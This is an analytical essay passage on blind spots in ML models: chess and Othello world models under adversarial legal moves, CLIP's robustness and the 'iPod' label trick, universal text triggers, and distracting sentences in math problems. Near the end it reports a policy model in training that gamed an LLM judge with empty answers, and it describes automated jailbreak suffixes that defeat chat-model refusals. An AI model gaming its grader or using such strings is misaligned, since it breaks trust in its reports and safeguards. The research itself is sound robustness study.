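At a 1% chance per move, more than half of all 60-move games would have no replacement. The championship model's 66% therefore suggests that it usually broke the rules after even one unexpected move. This is better evidence for coverage than the original error rates, because both models were perfect until something unusual happened. It still doesn't rule out the amount of training data as the explanation, since the training sets were the same as before.

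The paper's other main experiment helps to separate the two. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between points in Manhattan, using three kinds of route. Some models learned from shortest paths. Others learned from "noisy" shortest paths, which the researchers made by randomly changing the lengths of the streets, as traffic might. The rest learned from random walks. The researchers then forced the models to take random detours:

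| Training routes | Number of routes | Valid with no detours | 10% detours | 50% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 31 million | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 91 million | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The noisy set had more than ten times as many routes as the plain set, but the routes were of much the same kind. The model trained on it handled detours no better, even though it was also much larger. The random-walk set had only three times as many routes as the noisy set, yet nearly all the failures disappeared. This is the clearest evidence that coverage matters more than amount.

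Even so, the random-walk model had not learned an accurate map. When two routes led to the same intersection and had the same destination, it allowed the same continuations only half the time. Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map implied by the model's directions, which contained streets that had impossible orientations and passed over other streets.

A 2026 textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models*, concludes from the Othello results that a model learns the structure of a world only as far as its training data require. It argues that people write about what they find worth describing, so a model trained on their text learns something closer to a set of partly inconsistent sketches than to a full map. This is plausible, but the experiments compare human games with random ones, so they don't show that human text is worse than self-play data, which also leaves out most of the moves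 a strong player would reject.

### An adversary that plays only legal moves

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) asked whether chess models are sound. A model is sound if it never produces an illegal move after a legal sequence of moves, so a single counterexample disproves soundness. This definition also avoids a choice that Vafa and colleagues had to make, which is how much probability a model must give a move to count as allowing it.

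The researchers trained 24 transformers of the same size, each with 86 million adjustable weights. They used six sets of games:

- 500,000, 2 million and 10 million games of random legal moves
- 500,000 high-quality games, mostly by strong human players
- 8 million games in which Stockfish, a superhuman chess engine, played White against engines of various strengths
- 16 million human games from the website Lichess

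For each set, they trained one model to predict the next move in the usual way. They trained a second to spread its probability evenly over the legal moves, which teaches the rules more directly. The other two models had these same objectives but also had to report what was on each square.

The models trained on the three largest sets made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time on new games like those in their training data. The ordinary model trained on Lichess games scored 99.85%. These games average about 35 moves per player, so if the model played one side, it would make an illegal move in roughly one game in 20.

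The attacker always played White and always moved legally. It succeeded if the model broke the rules, either by making an illegal move or by wrongly declaring the game over. The strongest of the five main attacks looked one move ahead. It checked the model's possible replies to each legal move and chose the move that made some illegal reply most probable. Weaker attacks included playing random legal moves and playing the legal move to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

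Each attack began from 1,000 different openings of ten moves, taken from the model's own training games. None of the 24 models was sound, and for most of them at least one attack succeeded nearly every time. The table gives the results for the six models with ordinary training. Its last column uses a variant of the look-ahead attack that adds up the probabilities of the illegal replies instead of using only the highest:

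| Training games | Legal moves on new games | Random attacker succeeds | Look-ahead variant succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.34% | 95.4% | 100% |
| 2 million random | 99.14% | 85.4% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 99.86% | 67.3% | 99.4% |
| 500,000 human | 96.40% | 82.3% | 100% |
| 8 million engine | 99.77% | 14.9% | 64.4% |
| 16 million human | 99.85% | 10.7% | 48.1% |

Training on more random games clearly helps. With 20 times as many, the random attacker succeeded less often. The main look-ahead attack still succeeded 97.2% of the time against the largest random-game model, but it took about 51 moves on average, compared with 21 against the smallest.

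More surprisingly, the model trained on 10 million random games was much easier to break than the one trained on 8 million engine games, even though both made legal moves well over 99% of the time on familiar games. Random games should have produced the most robust models if coverage of legal positions were what mattered. With 500,000 training games, the look-ahead variant always broke models trained on either random or human games.

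### Why the random-game models broke more often

Part of the gap comes from what counted as a failure. In more than half of the look-ahead attack's successes against the largest random-game model, the model wrongly declared the game over. It made an illegal move in 44.5% of all games, which is not far above the attack's total success rate of about 39% against the Lichess model. The random-game model might have made more illegal moves if the games it wrongly declared over had continued, so this comparison makes it look somewhat better than it should.

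The games also differed in length. Against the random attacker, they averaged about 107 moves with the largest random-game model and 50 with the Lichess model. The Lichess model had learned to play reasonable chess, so it presumably checkmated a random opponent fairly quickly, which left fewer moves in which to make a mistake. The attacker provoked an illegal move in 9.3% of games with the random-game model and 4.9% with the Lichess model, which is about the same rate per move.

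Another 16.4% of the random-game model's games failed because of wrong endings, but many of its failures fall into neither group in the paper's breakdown. Some of them probably came late in very long games. The training data contained no game longer than 150 moves, and many models became extremely unreliable beyond that point.

The length problem is clearest with the objective that teaches all the legal moves. It raised the Lichess model's score on new games to 99.98%, but the random attacker's success rate also rose, from 10.7% to 91.4%. Those games averaged 132 moves. The objective rewarded good play much less, so games continued until they passed the length limit. The attacker's higher success rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model became worse at following the rules of chess. Balogh and Jelasity consider this objective better for learning the rules, because most attacks took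 longer to succeed.

Success rates therefore depend on playing strength and game length as well as knowledge of the rules. They don't show that human games teach the rules better than random games, nor do they support the opposite claim.

### From familiar openings to random ones

The Lichess model's apparent robustness depended partly on where the games started. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that its preference for good moves kept bringing games back to familiar kinds of position. To test this, they began games with random legal moves that were not in its training set:

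| Opening | Look-ahead attack succeeds | Random attacker succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 moves from training games | about 39% | 10.7% |
| 20 random moves | 66.7% | 24.4% |
| 40 random moves | 78.5% | 36.0% |
| 60 random moves | 86.4% | 49.5% |

The model trained on 16 million games by people of many strengths, yet it made illegal moves much more often in strange positions. This supports the coverage explanation in a limited sense, because even a large amount of human data left gaps in the legal positions it covered. KataGo's strength may hide its blind spot in a similar way, since good moves by both sides seldom lead to positions where a large ring of stones matters.

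The test's random openings were longer than its familiar ones, so some of the increase could come from starting later in the game. Familiar openings of 20, 40 and 60 moves would have separated the two effects. The test also shows that human games leave gaps, but not that random games fill them. Even after 60 random moves, the look-ahead attack succeeded less often against the Lichess model than against the largest random-game model in random openings from that model's own training data.

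The problem persisted when Balogh and Jelasity repeated the experiment with 24 models built on LLaMA, a newer transformer design. These models were generally easier to break. The look-ahead attack succeeded in 65.9% of games against the Lichess model with ordinary training and 97.9% of games against the largest random-game model. Both designs are transformers, so these results provide little evidence about networks that work very differently.

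### Losing track of the board

Unlike KataGo, which receives the current board, these chess models have to work out the board from a list of moves. An illegal move might therefore come from an error in tracking a piece rather than in interpreting the position.

Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, tested state tracking on its own. They trained several kinds of network on 10 million human games to report the complete state of the game after every move, including details such as whether a player may still castle. The largest models, with 35 to 43 million weights, were exactly right 99.95% to 99.99% of the time on new human games. On random games of the same length, they were right 96.6% to 99.0% of the time, so errors were at least about 20 times as common even though the rules were the same.

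Network structure also affected the results. At the smallest sizes, three recurrent designs, which update a running summary after each move, did much better than a transformer. As the models grew, the difference almost vanished on human games but persisted on random ones. One recurrent model was exactly right 98.7% of the time on random games of ordinary length but only 61.2% on full-length ones. Coverage and network structure both seem to matter, as they did with rings in Go.

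Results are better when the model receives the board. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a transformer with 270 million weights on more than 500 million positions from human games, with Stockfish's preferred move as the answer for each. They removed every position with more pieces of one type than a player starts with, such as three white queens, or with two bishops of one colour on squares of the same shade. Then they tested the model on those positions and other unfamiliar ones:

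| Test positions | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| Familiar positions | 100% |
| Puzzles with unusual sets of pieces | 99.6% |
| Other positions with too many pieces of one type | 97.2% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% |
| Up to 15 knights and 4 rooks for White | 90.2% |

This model therefore learned rules from human games that it could apply far outside its training data. That counts against the idea that a model needs examples of every kind of legal position. But the model was at least three times as large as the other chess models, so access to the board may not be the only reason for its success. It also made illegal moves in each unfamiliar set, even though no one chose the positions to make it fail. In the positions with many knights, its move matched Stockfish's first choice only 2% of the time. Its knowledge of the rules carried over much better than its judgement, which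 is the part that fails in KataGo.

A model can also learn to report the board accurately without making good use of that knowledge when it chooses moves. When Balogh and Jelasity trained models to report the contents of each square, those trained on the most data did so almost perfectly on new games, but this made little difference to how easily the attacks succeeded. Further tests suggested that the models' reports and their choices of move relied on largely separate parts of the same internal calculation.

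### A broadly pretrained model with narrow further training

The models discussed so far had no broad pretraining, except for some that Yuan and Søgaard tested. They compared seven language models pretrained on human text with the same networks started from random weights. After both versions were trained on 20,000 random Othello games, the pretrained version made more errors in six of the seven cases. This is a harsh test of pretraining, because the moves were bare labels for squares and ordinary text contains little information about them. Still, the general benefits of pretraining did not carry over to this task by themselves.

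Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, further trained a pretrained language model with 9 billion weights on two types of planning problem. The model had to rearrange stacks of blocks one block at a time in the first type and deliver packages by plane in the second. For each type, they compared training on equal numbers of efficient plans and random sequences of legal actions, which removes the difference in amount that complicates the Othello results.

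Training on random sequences and training on efficient plans both produced models that solved nearly all new problems of the same size. Emami and colleagues then checked whether a model gave every legal next action a higher probability than every illegal one. It did so about 81% of the time after training on random sequences, but only 9% of the time after training on efficient plans. Despite broad pretraining, the model with narrow further training often failed to separate legal actions from illegal ones in its output. A simple classifier could still read the distinction almost perfectly from the model's internal calculations.

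Coverage of positions may not explain the 81% score. The researchers also trained a model on random sequences that never returned to an earlier state, so that they would explore more of the possible states, and the score fell to about 29%. To avoid going back, the sequences had to leave out some legal actions, and the model may have learned to treat those actions as unlikely. Seeing any legal action chosen, useful or not, seems to have helped more on this measure than seeing more states.

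The benefit of breadth also depended on the task, even with the amount of training data held constant. Emami and colleagues trained the block-stacking models on problems with three to five blocks, then tested them on problems with six. The model trained on ordinary random sequences produced entirely legal plans 72% of the time but never reached the goal. The model trained on efficient plans reached the goal 59% of the time, and the one trained on random sequences without returns 53% of the time.

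### The missing test of human variety

None of these experiments isolates the variety of human play, the kind of breadth that most clearly distinguishes pretraining text from self-play. The nearest comparison is between Balogh and Jelasity's engine model and their Lichess model. Against the random attacker, the engine model made an illegal move in 12.1% of games and the Lichess model in 4.9%, with games of about the same length. Varied human play might explain the difference, but the Lichess training set also had twice as many games.

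No one also trained one of these small models on games that a single program had played against itself. In the engine games, Stockfish played one side against opponents of varying strength. A better experiment would train separate copies of the same network on three sets of 10 million games: one from a single engine playing itself, one from a few strong players, and one from thousands of players at every level. An adversary would then attack all three models from the same human, engine and random positions. Counting illegal moves per move, rather than per game, would reduce the effect of game length.

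Zahavy and colleagues varied the style of play within a team of AlphaZero players while keeping the number of games fixed. But all the games came from self-play, so the experiment tested variety among programs rather than among people.

These experiments are also limited by model size. The largest network has 9 billion weights and most have fewer than 300 million, while current language models are far larger. Larger models can do better. When Walker and Lyons roughly doubled the size of their models and kept the training games the same, their worst result on random games of ordinary length rose from 92.5% to 96.6%. A much larger model might learn general rules from human games where a small one learns shortcuts. It might also learn more shortcuts, and testing it on familiar games would not show which it had learned.

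## What broad data does for unfamiliar images and text

The chess, Othello and route-finding models were small, and nearly all learned from a single kind of data. Researchers have tested much broader training on images and ordinary text, where natural shifts are easier to collect. These tests are the best evidence for the prediction that broadly pretrained models have fewer blind spots.

### Measuring the gain

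Most of the image tests start from ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photos in 1,000 categories. Researchers later built shifted test sets for the same categories. ImageNetV2 repeats the original collection process, ObjectNet shows objects at odd angles and against random backgrounds, ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white drawings, and ImageNet-R contains art and other renditions.

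Accuracy on a shifted set is a poor measure of robustness by itself, because models that do better on ordinary ImageNet usually do better on the shifted sets too. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, dealt with this by fitting a curve through the results of 78 standard models. The curve gives the shifted accuracy to expect from a model's ordinary accuracy, and a model's effective robustness is how far it scores above the curve:

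effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted set − accuracy expected from the familiar set

The accuracies below come from an example in the paper, while the expected scores are invented:

| Model | Familiar set | Shifted set | Expected on shifted set | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 68% | +7 points |
| B | 90% | 76% | 80% | −4 points |

B is slightly more accurate on the shifted set, but only because it is a better classifier in general. A's accuracy drops much less than B's when the images change.

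Taori and colleagues tested 204 models, including 86 designed or trained to be robust. Training on more diverse data was the only approach that helped with several natural shifts, and the gains were usually small. On new image collections such as ImageNetV2, the best models they list were 1 to 2 points above the curve, though one model was 7.4 points above it on a test of consistency between neighbouring video frames. More data alone was not enough, since another model trained on 300 million images fell slightly below the curve on the new collections.

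### Pretrained text models in 2020

In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test on text. They trained models on one kind of text and tested them on another, for example training on short reviews by film critics and testing on long reviews by the public. On a sentence-similarity task, an older type of network without broad pretraining lost over 35% of its performance when the source of the sentences changed. RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer, did slightly better on the new source than on the old one.

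The pretrained models were also better at recognising unfamiliar text. When given text that wasn't a review, older film-review classifiers were often more confident than on real reviews. The pretrained classifiers were usually less confident than on real reviews, though far from reliably so. KataGo, by contrast, often stays confident until just before it loses a ring of stones.

Larger versions of the same model were no more robust than smaller ones, but RoBERTa was more robust than BERT, a similar model pretrained on less data. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the diversity of the data is part of the reason. The amount of data alone can't explain robustness, because BERT learned from about 3 billion tokens and outperformed models built on word lists derived from 840 billion.

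This result has limits. Hendrycks and colleagues compared drops in performance rather than effective robustness, and deliberately left out adversarial inputs. Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, compared ten models and found the pretrained ones were less robust than older ones when exposed to noisy data.

### CLIP

The largest gains on images came from CLIP, which OpenAI described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021). CLIP learned from 400 million images from the web and their accompanying text. It has two networks, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. Training makes the lists more alike for an image and its own caption, and less alike for mismatched pairs. To classify a photo, a user writes a description for each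 category, such as "a photo of a banana", and CLIP picks the description whose list is closest to the photo's.

CLIP can classify ImageNet photos without training on ImageNet. Used this way, it reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on test sets with different kinds of images by up to 75%. On ImageNetV2, for instance, CLIP lost 6 points of accuracy, while most models lost about 12.

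Radford and colleagues then fitted a simple classifier to CLIP's output using ImageNet's training photos. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, but average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly, and most of the effective robustness disappeared. So further training on narrow data can undo much of what broad pretraining provides, as it seemed to in Emami and colleagues' planning experiments.

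### Is variety the cause?

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, any of which might have made it more robust. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the effects of these differences in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

Researchers tested the effect of language by holding the images fixed. They recovered the titles, descriptions and tags originally posted with 463,622 ImageNet photos on the photo site Flickr. They trained one model on the photos with this text, as CLIP was trained, and another on the same photos with category labels. The two models were about equally robust, and both were far less robust than CLIP.

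Next they kept the varied images and removed nearly all the language. They used 15 million Flickr photos that were not part of ImageNet, and started from a network that had learned from these images without any text. They then trained it to classify the 11% of photos whose captions happened to name a single ImageNet category:

| Training on the 15 million photos | ImageNet | Average on shifted sets |
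|---|---|---|
| Images and captions, as in CLIP | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images alone, then category labels | 35.7% | 18.8% |

Both were more robust than models trained on ImageNet, so the choice of images mattered much more than the captions.

The other explanations for CLIP's robustness also failed. Earlier studies had found that training on a random subset of the data lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, which counts against training-set size as the cause. Radford and colleagues had found that the size and design of the network made no difference to CLIP's robustness. Fang and colleagues also tested more than a hundred wordings of the category descriptions and trained models on ImageNet with objectives like CLIP's, but neither the wording nor the objectives explained the gain.

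This experiment is good support for the argument from data, and it is better controlled than any comparison between Go engines and language models. But Flickr photos differ from ImageNet's in many ways besides variety, so the experiment shows that the source of the images matters but not which property of the source is responsible.

### Were the unfamiliar images really unfamiliar?

One objection is that CLIP might do well on the shifted sets because it trained on very similar images. Its 400 million web images probably include plenty of sketches, paintings and oddly placed objects.

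Exact copies of test images in the training data explain very little of CLIP's performance. Radford and colleagues checked 35 test sets for overlap with the training data and found a median of 2.2%, which rarely changed a score by more than 0.1 points. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, removed close matches as well. From about 201 million training images, they deleted any that resembled a test sketch more closely than ImageNet's nearest training image did. Deleting these 8.3 million images only lowered accuracy on the sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%. The curve for ImageNet models predicts about 14% for a model with the same ordinary accuracy, so the effective robustness was still around 31 points.

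However, that training set still contained millions of drawings of other things. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, went further and removed the whole style. They trained a program to tell photos from renditions such as drawings and paintings, then trained CLIP models on three sets of 57 million images:

| Training images | Accuracy on photos | Accuracy on renditions |
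|---|---|---|
| Photos only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photos, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample from the web | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions, such as drawings, when it was trained without them, so most of its apparent ability to handle a new style came from having trained on that style. On test sets of photos that differed from the training data, however, the model trained only on photos was as robust as one trained on the full range of web images. The objection is therefore strong for drawings and weaker for unusual photos, although web photos presumably include many odd angles and backgrounds.

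CLIP also did badly on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Such digits were almost absent from its training images, and it read only 88% of the set correctly, which was worse than a very simple classifier working directly on the pixels. People find these digits easy, so this looks like a blind spot that remained even after training on 400 million images. Radford and colleagues say CLIP's approach amounts to hoping that varied enough data will leave nothing unfamiliar, which they call "a naive assumption that, as MNIST demonstrates, is easy to violate".

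### How far variety reaches

Variety does help with styles that are missing from the training data, but less than examples of the style would. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, trained small CLIP models on different mixtures of styles while keeping the amount of data about the same. All the models then had to identify the same sketches:

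| Training images | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost entirely photos | 19.5% |
| Photos and four other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| The four other styles and sketches of some other test categories | 28.1% |
| The four other styles and sketches of unrelated objects | 36.9% |
| Varied styles, including sketches of the tested objects | 44.3% |

Adding other styles closed about 43% of the gap between the first row and the last. More surprisingly, adding sketches of some objects made the model slightly worse at identifying sketches of the others (third row). Kempf and colleagues suspected that it had learned to assume a sketch always shows one of the objects it had seen sketched. Sketches of unrelated objects did not encourage this mistake, and they helped. Similarly, training KataGo on seeded examples of some rings did not teach it to handle all rings.

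Variety in the training images barely helped the model recognize rough doodles. A model trained on doodles of some objects identified about half of the new doodles of those objects, but only 1.7% of doodles of other objects. Its internal calculations for doodles had less in common with those for other styles, so what it learned from photos and paintings carried over poorly.

Broad training did better in a more recent test. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced six distortions that should be very rare even on the web, such as covering a picture with patches of other images or rebuilding it from bent vertical lines. One large model, pretrained on web images and then trained on ImageNet, identified 99.8% of the undistorted images and between 24.6% and 88.2% of the distorted ones.

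Those are large drops, but people found the images hard too. Nineteen volunteers sorted the same kinds of image in a laboratory, with 2.5 seconds per image. The best models matched or beat the best person on most distortions, although people did better on the strongest vertical lines. A blind spot is an error that a competent human wouldn't make, so most of these errors probably don't count as blind spots. But the models' mistakes overlapped only weakly with people's, so a model with a good average can still fail on some images that people find easy.

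Leaked test data is still a problem for newer models that handle both images and text. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained such models on test questions and found that they failed when the questions were changed in controlled ways. A high score on a published test is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless someone also tests the model on new versions of the questions.

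### Adversarial images

None of these shifts involves an opponent. To make an adversarial image, an attacker starts with a photo that the model classifies correctly and limits how much each colour value may change, such as to 2 steps on a scale of 255. The attacker then calculates which way to move each value to make the correct description match the photo less well, moves them all slightly, and repeats. A 224 by 224 pixel photo has about 150,000 colour values, so changes too small for a person to notice can add up to a wrong answer.

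Broad data does not prevent this. *Robust CLIP* (2024) describes CLIP as vulnerable to such attacks in the same way ordinary image classifiers are, and *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found it more vulnerable than standard ImageNet models. Gleave had expected more pretraining data to make a model harder to fool, and CLIP is a counterexample.

Existing defences use the attack itself rather than broader data. According to *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025), further training on adversarial images makes CLIP more robust, and so does altering a suspicious image to counteract the attack before classifying it.

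### The apple labelled "iPod"

This kind of attack usually requires access to the network's weights, but anyone with a pen could also fool CLIP. When OpenAI's researchers taped a piece of paper with the word "iPod" to an apple, CLIP identified the apple as an iPod. Gizmodo reported that CLIP was more confident in this answer than it had been in the correct one. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* describes how the same method made CLIP identify a dog as a pizza.

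CLIP's broader training removed some blind spots but seems to have added this one. Captions often repeat words that appear in the picture, so learning to read helps CLIP match the two. Some of its internal units came to respond to an idea in any form, such as one that responds to a photo of a spider, the written word "spider" and a drawing of Spider-Man. A written label in an image can therefore lead CLIP to choose the wrong description. A classifier trained only on photos of apples and iPods would be much less likely to learn to read the label.

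The problem persists in models newer than CLIP. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of 1,162 photos of objects with misleading words next to them. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which applies the same trick to household robots, reports that the average accuracy of the 99 models tested on these photos fell by 26%. *SCAM* also reports that models with larger language networks were less vulnerable, so this weakness may shrink as models grow.

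### Lower error rates and determined attackers

If broad training reduces a model's error rate on unusual photos from 40% to 10%, an ordinary user sees a quarter as many mistakes on them. But an attacker who can try 50 unrelated, unaltered photos of this kind still has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one that the model gets wrong, since 0.9^50 is about 0.005.

A defender of the prediction can therefore claim that broadly pretrained models make fewer errors under natural shift, especially when their training data includes something similar to the new inputs. That is an improvement, but a Go engine that handled more of the rings that form by accident could still lose when Pelrine built one on purpose.

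The prediction is less convincing if "fewer" means fewer kinds of failure, because the training that made CLIP better at sketches also made it vulnerable to the label trick. It is least convincing if "fewer" means that failures are harder to find. The cyclic attack took more than a thousand GPU-days to discover, while fooling CLIP took a pen and paper. Language models may be different, but the short strings that mislead them on many inputs give some reason to doubt it.

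## Short strings that mislead language models on many inputs

A word written on paper made CLIP mistake an apple for an iPod, and a few added words can also mislead text-only models. A universal trigger is a short string that causes errors when added to many different inputs. Once someone finds a trigger, anyone can copy it. If broad pretraining prevents blind spots, these triggers should be rare or weak in language models, because a competent human would usually ignore the added text.

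### Triggers for text classifiers

By 2018 researchers knew that irrelevant words could mislead a model. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) reports that four phrases with no real content, when added to questions, together reduced a question-answering model's accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%. The phrases contained words that the model relied on to choose an operation, such as finding the last item or the smallest. Phrases without such words reduced its accuracy only to 27.1%.

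Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, automated the search. They looked for the trigger *t* that minimises this average over many inputs *x*:

average of −log P(wrong answer | *t* + *x*)

The search minimises the usual training loss, but with a wrong answer as the target. It changes the words of the trigger and keeps the network's weights fixed. Because it averages the loss over many inputs, it favours words that work on most of them.

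The table shows some results. The last row comes from a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither:

| Task | Added text | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise positive film reviews | Three words | 86.2% | 29.1% |
| Recognise negative film reviews | Three words | 86.6% | 23.6% |
| Recognise that one sentence follows from another | "nobody" | 89.5% | 0.03% |

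Putting "championship" in front of a sentence reduced accuracy to 0.83%, almost the same effect as "nobody". The model's answers are much harder to defend with "championship", because "nobody" arguably changes the sentence's meaning, so a person might also answer differently.

Most of these classifiers had learned their task from a single dataset, so they provide little evidence about broad pretraining. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model trained on a wide range of web text, is a better test. Wallace and colleagues made a nonsensical six-token trigger for the version with 117 million weights, which then produced explicitly racist statements in 63% of 100 samples. The same trigger worked nearly as often (58%) on a version about three times as large.

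### Why one string can work on many inputs

A trigger can work on many inputs if the model gives certain words too much weight. Wallace and colleagues measured how strongly each word in the sentence-pair dataset went with each answer, using pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, answer) = log [ P(word and answer) / (P(word) × P(answer)) ]

Suppose a third of all pairs are contradictions, but 95% of the pairs with "nobody" in the second sentence are. The ratio inside the brackets is 0.95 / 0.33, or about 2.9, so the word is strong evidence of a contradiction. In the real dataset, "nobody" was the word most strongly linked to contradictions. Words from the top of this list worked as triggers without any search. For example, "no" reduced one model's accuracy to 2.26%.

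The word "nobody" could override the rest of the input in a classifier that adds up evidence from each word. Suppose the original sentences contribute +3 in favour of "follows", which corresponds to a probability of 95%, and "nobody" contributes −8. The total is then −5, and the probability falls below 1%. "Nobody" would also outweigh nearly any other pair of sentences, since few would contribute more than +8. Treating "nobody" as strong evidence against "follows" takes little computation and is usually right on the training data, much like the rule that Wu thinks KataGo uses to count liberties.

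Word associations only partly explain why these triggers work. Wallace and colleagues also attacked models that answer questions by picking out a phrase from a paragraph. Against these models, triggers made from strongly associated words did little better than adding the wrong answer alone. But when the researchers cut each question down to its first word, such as "who", the full triggers worked 96% to 100% of the time. The models largely picked a phrase that suited the type of question, and the triggers supplied one.

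Models trained on the same data tend to learn the same shortcuts, which helps explain why triggers transfer between them. In the sentence-pair task, a model that was not used in the search lost about as much accuracy as the two that were. Transfer was less reliable in the paragraph task. One trigger for "who" questions worked 48.3% of the time on the model it was made for and 4.2% on another.

Pretraining can spread a trigger further because developers build many systems from the same pretrained model. *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (2022) describes triggers found on the pretrained model RoBERTa that caused errors in six classification tasks and also worked on BERT. Some consisted of button labels and bits of code from web pages, which the paper attributes to unclean training data.

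### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

Reasoning models write out long workings before they answer, which might help them to ignore distractions. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, tested this with a method they call CatAttack:

1. They collected 2,000 mathematics problems and set aside 382 that DeepSeek V3, a fairly cheap model, already got wrong.
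2. For each of the other 1,618, GPT-4o added text before or after the problem, and revised it up to 20 times until V3 gave a wrong answer. This succeeded for 574 problems.
3. They gave the 574 altered problems to DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model, which got 114 wrong.
4. They checked these results by hand. About 60% of the altered problems still meant the same as the originals, and R1 had made a real mistake on about 80% of those. That leaves roughly 55 of the original 1,618.

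The researchers then chose three sentences that could go with any problem. One advises the reader to save at least 20% of their earnings, one says that cats sleep for most of their lives, and one asks whether the answer could be around 175. They tested each sentence on 225 problems, using R1 and a smaller model trained on R1's answers. The table compares the models' error rates with their normal rates:

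| Added sentence | R1 | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Savings advice | 1.7 times | 1.94 times |
| Cat fact | 1.0 times | 1.24 times |
| Question about 175 | 2.0 times | 1.24 times |
| Any of the three | 3.0 times | 2.83 times |

The paper's main claim, that the triggers raised R1's error rate from 1.5% to 4.5%, comes from the last row. That row counts a problem as a failure if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer, which gives R1 three chances to fail. If R1 has a 1.5% chance of an error on each attempt and the errors are independent, three attempts without any trigger would produce at least one error 4.4% of the time. Errors probably cluster on the harder problems, which would lower that figure, but the error rates for individual sentences are still a better measure of the triggers' effect.

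Their effects were small. The cat fact did not raise R1's error rate, although according to the paper's abstract it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. The question about 175 doubled the rate, but only from about three errors to about seven on 225 problems.

The question about 175 may work as a hint rather than a distraction. In one geometry problem, R1 normally found the correct answer, 61. With the question added, it got stuck in contradictions and chose 175 because the problem seemed to suggest it. A struggling student might do the same, so this isn't clearly a blind spot.

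The sentences also made some answers much longer. R1's response was more than 1.5 times its original length in 28% of cases, and OpenAI's o1's was in 26.4%. Some of this may be normal variation between attempts at the same problem.

### Empty answers that pass as correct

Language models that grade other models' answers have a much clearer blind spot. Developers use these judges in reinforcement learning when a simple program cannot check the answer. The judge receives a question, a reference answer and a response, and decides whether the response is correct.

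Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered the problem when a training run went wrong. The model in training had begun to give very short responses such as "Solution", with nothing after it, and the judge kept marking them correct. The researchers then tried ten empty responses, including a colon and a blank space, on five sets of questions. The table shows how often several judges accepted them:

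| Judge | Average | Worst combination of response and question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Language-model judges from several developers can accept a colon as the answer to a mathematics problem. No competent human would make this mistake, so it fits the definition of a blind spot well.

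Given the question, the reference answer and the response, Qwen2.5 72B accepted 87.6% of empty responses to one set of school mathematics problems. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question, it stopped accepting them. The judge may sometimes solve the problem itself, find that its solution matches the reference, and overlook the empty response.

The discovery also supports the missing-adversary explanation. Training rewarded the model whenever the judge's output was yes, so it was in effect a search for the judge's mistakes, though nobody had intended to build an adversary.

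### Strings that defeat refusals

The best-known universal triggers make chat models answer harmful requests that they would normally refuse. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues found such strings through an automated search on small open models. The strings also worked on commercial models that the researchers could not inspect, succeeding up to 84% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% against PaLM 2, but only 2.1% against Claude. Zou and colleagues suggest that the GPT models were easier targets because one of the open models had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs, which again points to shared training data as a cause of transfer.

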